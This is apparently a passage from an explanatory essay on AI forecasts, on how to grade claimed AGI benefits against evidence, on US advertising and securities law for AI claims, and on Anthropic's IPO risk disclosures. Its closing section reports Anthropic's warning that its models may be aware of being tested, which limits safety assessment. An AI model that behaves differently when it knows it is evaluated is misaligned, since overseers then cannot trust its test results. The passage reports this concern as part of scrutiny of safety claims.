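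The filing also says that Anthropic's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If they still wrote 10% of it by hand, each would be typing 4.5 times as much code as in 2024, which is hard to believe. Either Claude's true share is well above 90%, or the two figures count different things. At a share of 98%, engineers would be writing roughly as much by hand as in 2024.

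Even an accurate figure for the share of code AI writes doesn't show how much of the work it does. Kwa points out that producing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. An engineer who asks Claude for a feature, rejects two versions and merges the third has written none of the code but has done much of the thinking. People who took Amodei's forecast to mean that programmers would be 90% redundant by September were adding a claim he had explicitly avoided.

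The forecast was still more useful than most, because it had a number and a deadline. Many listeners thought it absurd in March 2025, and within about 18 months it had come true at the company he knew best.

### Forecasts that came too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters 172 questions, including whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

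A single miss of this kind can be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. But the misses continued after the olympiad. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million prize. By the end of 2026, AI had solved, or substantially helped to solve, two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. The experts weren't wrong to think this more likely than not, but they allowed 15 years for something that took about one.

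The panel's forecasts for time horizons became outdated even faster. In April and May 2026 the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The same experts expected a horizon of eight hours in 2030. At METR's old doubling time of seven months, Mythos's horizon would reach eight hours by about February 2027, so the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply.

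In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. A month later, Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours and solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours by December.

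METR's November estimate for the best public models was 27 hours, close to the January forecast that Cotra had abandoned. But METR had switched to new, harder tasks, and a model that scores 27 hours on those might have scored far higher on the old ones. Cotra had predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to measure such models. Her January forecast may have been too low and her February one too high.

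The AI Futures Project similarly revised its forecasts. At the end of 2025 it moved its date for fully automated coding from 2027 to the 2030s, and Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. His median for that milestone moved to mid-2028 in April 2026. In August the group estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and in November it brought forward its date for the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a date that moves by years within eleven months has a wide margin of error.

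### How far to trust executives, experts and trend lines

Executives at AI companies have predicted what their own systems will soon be able to do, which they can see months before anyone else, much more reliably than how quickly other people will use those systems. Amodei's code forecast was right inside Anthropic, where the staff build the tool, use it all day and need nobody's permission, but it was wrong for everyone else. An executive's date for something that depends on hospitals, schools or road regulators therefore deserves much less weight than the same executive's date for the next model's abilities.

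Experts and superforecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics and software, so their dates for such tasks are probably too late. It's less clear whether their dates for AGI are too late, because the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation, including many where progress is hard to check. Experts sometimes overestimate AI too, as a different group did when asked how much it would help programmers in METR's 2025 trial. The panel does publish its probabilities and exact definitions, so other people can find its mistakes, which is rarely possible with a speech.

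Trend lines have the best record for forecasting AI's software abilities a year or two ahead. In early 2025, METR predicted that within a decade agents would independently complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. Within two years, agents were completing days-long tasks about half the time. Forecasting AGI from the same trend requires extending it for years and applying it to kinds of work the trend doesn't cover. METR has made a first attempt to test how far that is justified, using new judgement tasks, on which models did badly.

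These examples are not a fair sample, because people remember forecasts that went spectacularly wrong and tend to forget unremarkable ones that came true on time. The 172 questions from 2022 are better evidence than famous quotations, because the institute chose them before anyone knew the answers.

No one has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, but some of the boldest forecasts can be checked soon. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated that prediction in testable form and gave it about a 6% chance. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 for its Superhuman AI Researcher will also be easy to check. If the leading companies are still competing to hire human researchers in 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecast was wrong.

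## How can a reader tell a demonstrated benefit from a projected one?

A benefit is demonstrated when people have already gained something in real use and someone has measured the gain against a fair comparison. It is projected when it depends on systems, uses or conditions that don't exist yet. Lists of AGI benefits mix the two, sometimes in one sentence, but a reader can usually separate them by asking these questions in order:

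1. Does the system exist? If not, the benefit is a forecast, and the reader can skip to question 7.
2. Is the system general-purpose or specialised?
3. What kind of evidence is there?
4. Who measured the result, and against what?
5. Is the system reliable enough for this use?
6. Which later steps, such as drug trials or staff training, are missing?
7. What date does the claim give, and what would count as failure?

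People who promote AGI often blur the distinction between specific tools and general-purpose AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) recounts the linguist Emily Bender's argument that citing the benefits of specific, well-defined tools gives the pursuit of AGI undeserved credit. Her complaint is fair for self-driving cars and hurricane forecasts, but weaker for mathematics, where general-purpose models have done the work themselves.

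The second half of Question 4 is easier to forget. For example, a company could truthfully have advertised the ordinary chatbot's practice results from the Turkish school trial without mentioning the exam.

### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence below run from the furthest from public benefit to the closest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The company says the system works | Outsiders can't check |
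| Demonstration | The system worked at least once | The company chose which attempt to show |
| Benchmark | It does well on a fixed set of tasks | Leaked answers, or tasks unlike the job |
| Field test | It works in real conditions | No fair comparison, or unusual users |
| Controlled trial | The system caused the gain | Too short, too small or too narrow |
| Population outcome | Many people are better off | Something else may have caused it |

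A demonstration can show even less than the table suggests. The truck maker Nikola released a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road, but according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, the truck was rolling downhill. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes the case, which Nikola settled for $125 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

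The order is only a rough ranking of quality. A machine-checked proof settles a mathematical claim without any trial. A comparison of Waymo's cars over 271 million miles is stronger evidence than many small trials would be, even though nobody randomly assigned passengers to the cars. National productivity figures come closest to measuring what the public gains, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the change. The best evidence for a benefit is therefore a trial showing that AI caused it, followed by a record showing that it continued in ordinary use.

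Evidence also has to match the claim, so a four-week trial of an AI tutor can't establish the effect of years of tutoring.

### IBM's eight sectors

Mucci and Stryker credit all eight of their applications to AGI, which doesn't exist, so every entry is a projection under question 1. The table instead shows how much of each benefit existing systems already provide, which is more useful to know.

| Sector | Type of AI | Best evidence | Missing | Grade |
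|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | General-purpose | Staged rollout: 15% more problems solved per hour | Reliable work without staff | Demonstrated as an aid to staff |
| Coding | General-purpose | Several trials, mostly positive | Measured value to software users | Mostly demonstrated |
| Vehicles and exploration | Specialised | 82% fewer injury crashes | Freeways, most cities, all exploration | Demonstrated on some city streets |
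| Healthcare | Both | Large trials in screening and clinics | Longer lives, new cures | Some care demonstrated, cures projected |
| Education | General-purpose | Short trials, modest gains | Years of use | Partly demonstrated |
| Manufacturing | Mostly specialised | Surveys of firms | Gains from newer models | Older tools only |
| Finance | Both | Executives' estimates | Independent measurement | Fraud checks only |
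| Research | Both | Machine-checked proofs | Laboratory results, treatments | Demonstrated in mathematics |

A single grade for a sector hides differences between its applications. Mucci and Stryker's entry on vehicles includes machines that explore caves and drones that search for survivors after disasters, and Waymo's record doesn't show that either works.

Mucci and Stryker imagine an AGI that spots a change of mood on social media and warns a hedge fund of a downturn. A bank could test such a system by counting its correct warnings and false alarms. But accurate warnings might not make the public any better off, because a fund that sells early passes the loss to the buyer. Mucci and Stryker write that some firms already use limited versions of these tools and that people would still have to make the final decisions.

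### Turning a promise into a forecast

Mucci and Stryker's AGI tutor adjusts its pace and difficulty to each pupil. They give no date and no size for the gain. A version that someone could score might read:

*By 31 December 2032, at least three published randomised trials, each with 2,000 or more pupils, will have tested a general-purpose AI tutor for a full school year. On average, those pupils will score at least 0.2 standard deviations higher than pupils taught as usual, on a test that the developer didn't write and that pupils take without AI.*

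Each condition makes it harder to defend the forecast if it is wrong. The required length excludes four-week trials, and the test rules exclude gains that last only while people are using the chatbot. The forecast uses an average because if researchers ran twenty trials, one might reach 0.2 by luck. The forecast fails if fewer than three such trials exist by the deadline. It doesn't mention AGI, so nobody can defend it by arguing about what counts as AGI.

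The target is demanding but not absurd. Earlier trials of AI tutoring, most of them short, found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, while the median trial of any kind in education found 0.10. The Brier score is usually the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, though the Princeton researchers subtracted it from 1. In the usual form, a forecaster who gives the statement a 40% chance would score 0.36 if it came true and 0.16 if it didn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A claim that something "might" happen can't be scored because it gives no probability.

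### Multiplying the steps

Some promises depend on AI that nobody has built. Take the claim that by 2045 most Alzheimer's patients in rich countries will receive a drug that stops the disease from getting worse. Three things have to happen, and the probabilities here are only for illustration:

- Powerful AI arrives by the end of 2035: 50%.
- If it does, such a drug wins approval in time: 60%.
- If the drug wins approval, most patients get it by 2045: 50%.

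The chance of all three steps is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. If each step were 80% likely, the whole claim would still be only 51% likely.

A forecaster has to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. One who asks how often patients get new drugs in general, instead of how fast they would get one that stops Alzheimer's, will probably set the last probability too low.

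The calculation also leaves out the chance that ordinary research produces the drug if powerful AI doesn't arrive. If that chance is 10%, it adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points, for a total of 20%. On these numbers, powerful AI would triple the chance of the drug, from 10% to 30%, which is a large benefit even though the promised drug probably won't be developed.

Sceptics can misuse this method by dividing a benefit into so many steps that it looks unlikely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of 11%. Three or four separate steps are usually enough.

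### Why all eight at once is so much less likely

Suppose the eight sectors face the same odds as the Alzheimer's drug, with a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives and, if it does, a 30% chance that each sector delivers its promised benefit on time. No sector delivers without powerful AI. If success in one sector doesn't otherwise affect the others, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.5 × 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 30,000.

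If the eight sectors were independent, the chance of the full list coming true would be 0.15⁸, or about 1 in 3.9 million. The shared cause makes that 128 times as likely, but the full list is still far less likely than any one item on it.

| Chance for each sector if powerful AI arrives | One named sector | All eight | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 0.003% | 47% |
| 60% | 30% | 0.8% | 50% |
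| 90% | 45% | 22% | 50% |

Sectors may share more than one cause, so quick adoption in hospitals might go with quick adoption in schools and factories. Suppose each sector's chance is 50% in a world that adopts AI quickly and 10% in one that doesn't, and the two worlds are equally likely. The average is still 30%, but the chance of all eight rises to about 1 in 500. The whole list can never be more likely than its least likely item, however closely the sectors move together.

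The last column shows why a list rarely looks like a complete failure. If powerful AI arrives and each of the eight sectors has a 30% chance of delivering its promised benefit, then on average 2.4 will deliver, and the chance that at least one will is 94%. A company could cite that one sector as proof that its list was right.

### What US law asks of advertisers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, requires advertisers to answer something close to the first five questions. They need a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. The FTC (1984) decides how much evidence is enough by considering the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field think reasonable, among other factors. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. For claims about health or safety, the FTC's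 *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence.

A company that makes an advertising claim without evidence breaks the FTC's rule even if later research supports the claim, although the FTC may then decide that suing isn't worthwhile.

Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model only for academic writing. The FTC's final order bars the company from making accuracy claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

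The FTC has narrowed its work on AI but still brings cases over deceptive AI claims. The law firm Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how in December 2025 the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could help users fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. The FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) made Cox Media Group and two other firms pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an "Active Listening" marketing service supposedly powered by AI. Mondaq's *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases over AI claims in 2025 and notes that the same standard of evidence applies to claims aimed at businesses, the audience for IBM's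 and Google Cloud's pages.

Even so, the rule probably doesn't cover most of the promises on those pages. It applies to objective claims about the product on sale, and IBM sells watsonx, not AGI. A sentence about what AGI might do for schools contains no claim about watsonx that the FTC could test. IBM's figure of $6 saved per customer call is much closer to the kind of statement an advertiser has to support.

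### When a claim about AI becomes fraud

US securities law separately protects investors by forbidding false statements about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would very likely consider important. Nisli (2026), in *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?*, points out that the law covers private start-ups as well as listed companies, and that the SEC has needed no new legal theory to apply it to AI.

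Prosecutors and the SEC allege that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases without human help. They say the real rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Earlier SEC cases over AI claims ended in settlements, so a trial would be the first full test of how far the law reaches, according to Quinn Emanuel.

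A case from August 2026 is closer to the promises on AGI lists because it involved predictions. GenesisAI, a start-up that planned a marketplace for AI models, raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors using revenue forecasts as high as $250 million for 2024. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the forecasts had no reasonable basis, since the marketplace was in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000 in total, without admitting the allegations.

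The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports that the SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. All three concern products or businesses that, by the SEC's account, didn't work or didn't exist. None concerns a sincere but overconfident prediction about what AI will do for humanity in ten years, which would be very hard to prosecute.

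### Predictions in a first share sale

Since 1995, US law has given listed companies a "safe harbour" for predictions. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors can't win a private lawsuit over a failed prediction if the company labelled it as a prediction and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the company knew it was false or misleading.

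Congress's safe harbour excludes predictions made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Amodei's video, which predicted that major diseases would become "relics of the past", was part of Anthropic's IPO roadshow, so the safe harbour probably doesn't cover it.

Companies going public can still use "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that courts developed. It can protect a forecast that comes with sufficient warnings and no intent to deceive, though the law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that the exact standard varies between courts. Companies that rely on it have good reason to warn investors about every risk they can think of.

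The law professor Amanda Rose argues that excluding IPOs stops managers from making nearly all public projections just when investors could use them. If she is right, the rule also discourages forecasts that readers can check against results. Disappointed shareholders would have much more to sue over if a prospectus named a year for curing Alzheimer's than if it said "potentially curing."

### Anthropic's benefits and its 93 pages of risks

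Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests* quotes the benefits, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* quotes more from a draft that Reuters had seen. Mint and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describe the risks. Many of the benefits and risks come from the same abilities.

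| Subject | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | "Potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and major infectious diseases | Criminals use AI to develop biological weapons |
| Economy | A "powerful lever for economic growth" | AI displaces or eliminates jobs |
| Research | Faster science and drug discovery | Models improve faster than Anthropic can test and safeguard them |
| Independence | AI that works for weeks with little human help | AI that does harm at scale without human intervention |

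In the passages these outlets quote, neither column has a probability or a date. Anthropic also does not guarantee its central promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", defined as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and quotes the warning that "we cannot assure you" the company will achieve it.

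Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX, which went public in June, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to them, or 14%. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus had about 80 pages on risks and 48 describing the business.

Long risk sections are routine, so Anthropic's doesn't by itself show that the company privately expects more harm than good. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Observer reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google were already warning shareholders about AI in 2024, in sections that companies often use to prevent lawsuits. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, agrees about the motive. In a February 2026 speech, he called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers"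 and recalled that the SEC expected two or three pages when it extended them to annual reports in 2005 (quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*).

The objection is right that the number of pages reflects legal caution rather than the likelihood of harm, since a company can lose a lawsuit for omitting a risk but not for omitting a benefit. The newsletter thezvi even argues, after a close reading, that Anthropic plays down the danger, because most of the filing is boilerplate and the passages on existential risk are brief.

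The objection is weaker when applied to the disclosure's content. Losing key staff is a risk at any company, but few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could threaten humanity's existence. When CNBC asked SEC Chair Paul Atkins about that warning in September, he called it "an unusual type of disclosure" and said he hadn't seen it before, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI Risk Disclosures*.

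One warning in Anthropic's draft bears directly on the lists of benefits. Anthropic wrote that its models may be aware of its tests, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A buyer who asks who measured a system and whether it is reliable enough should know that its maker has doubts about its own measurements. Few readers will get that far into the 93 pages. Atkins has suggested moving hazards that every company faces into a shared public list, which would make warnings like this one much easier to find.
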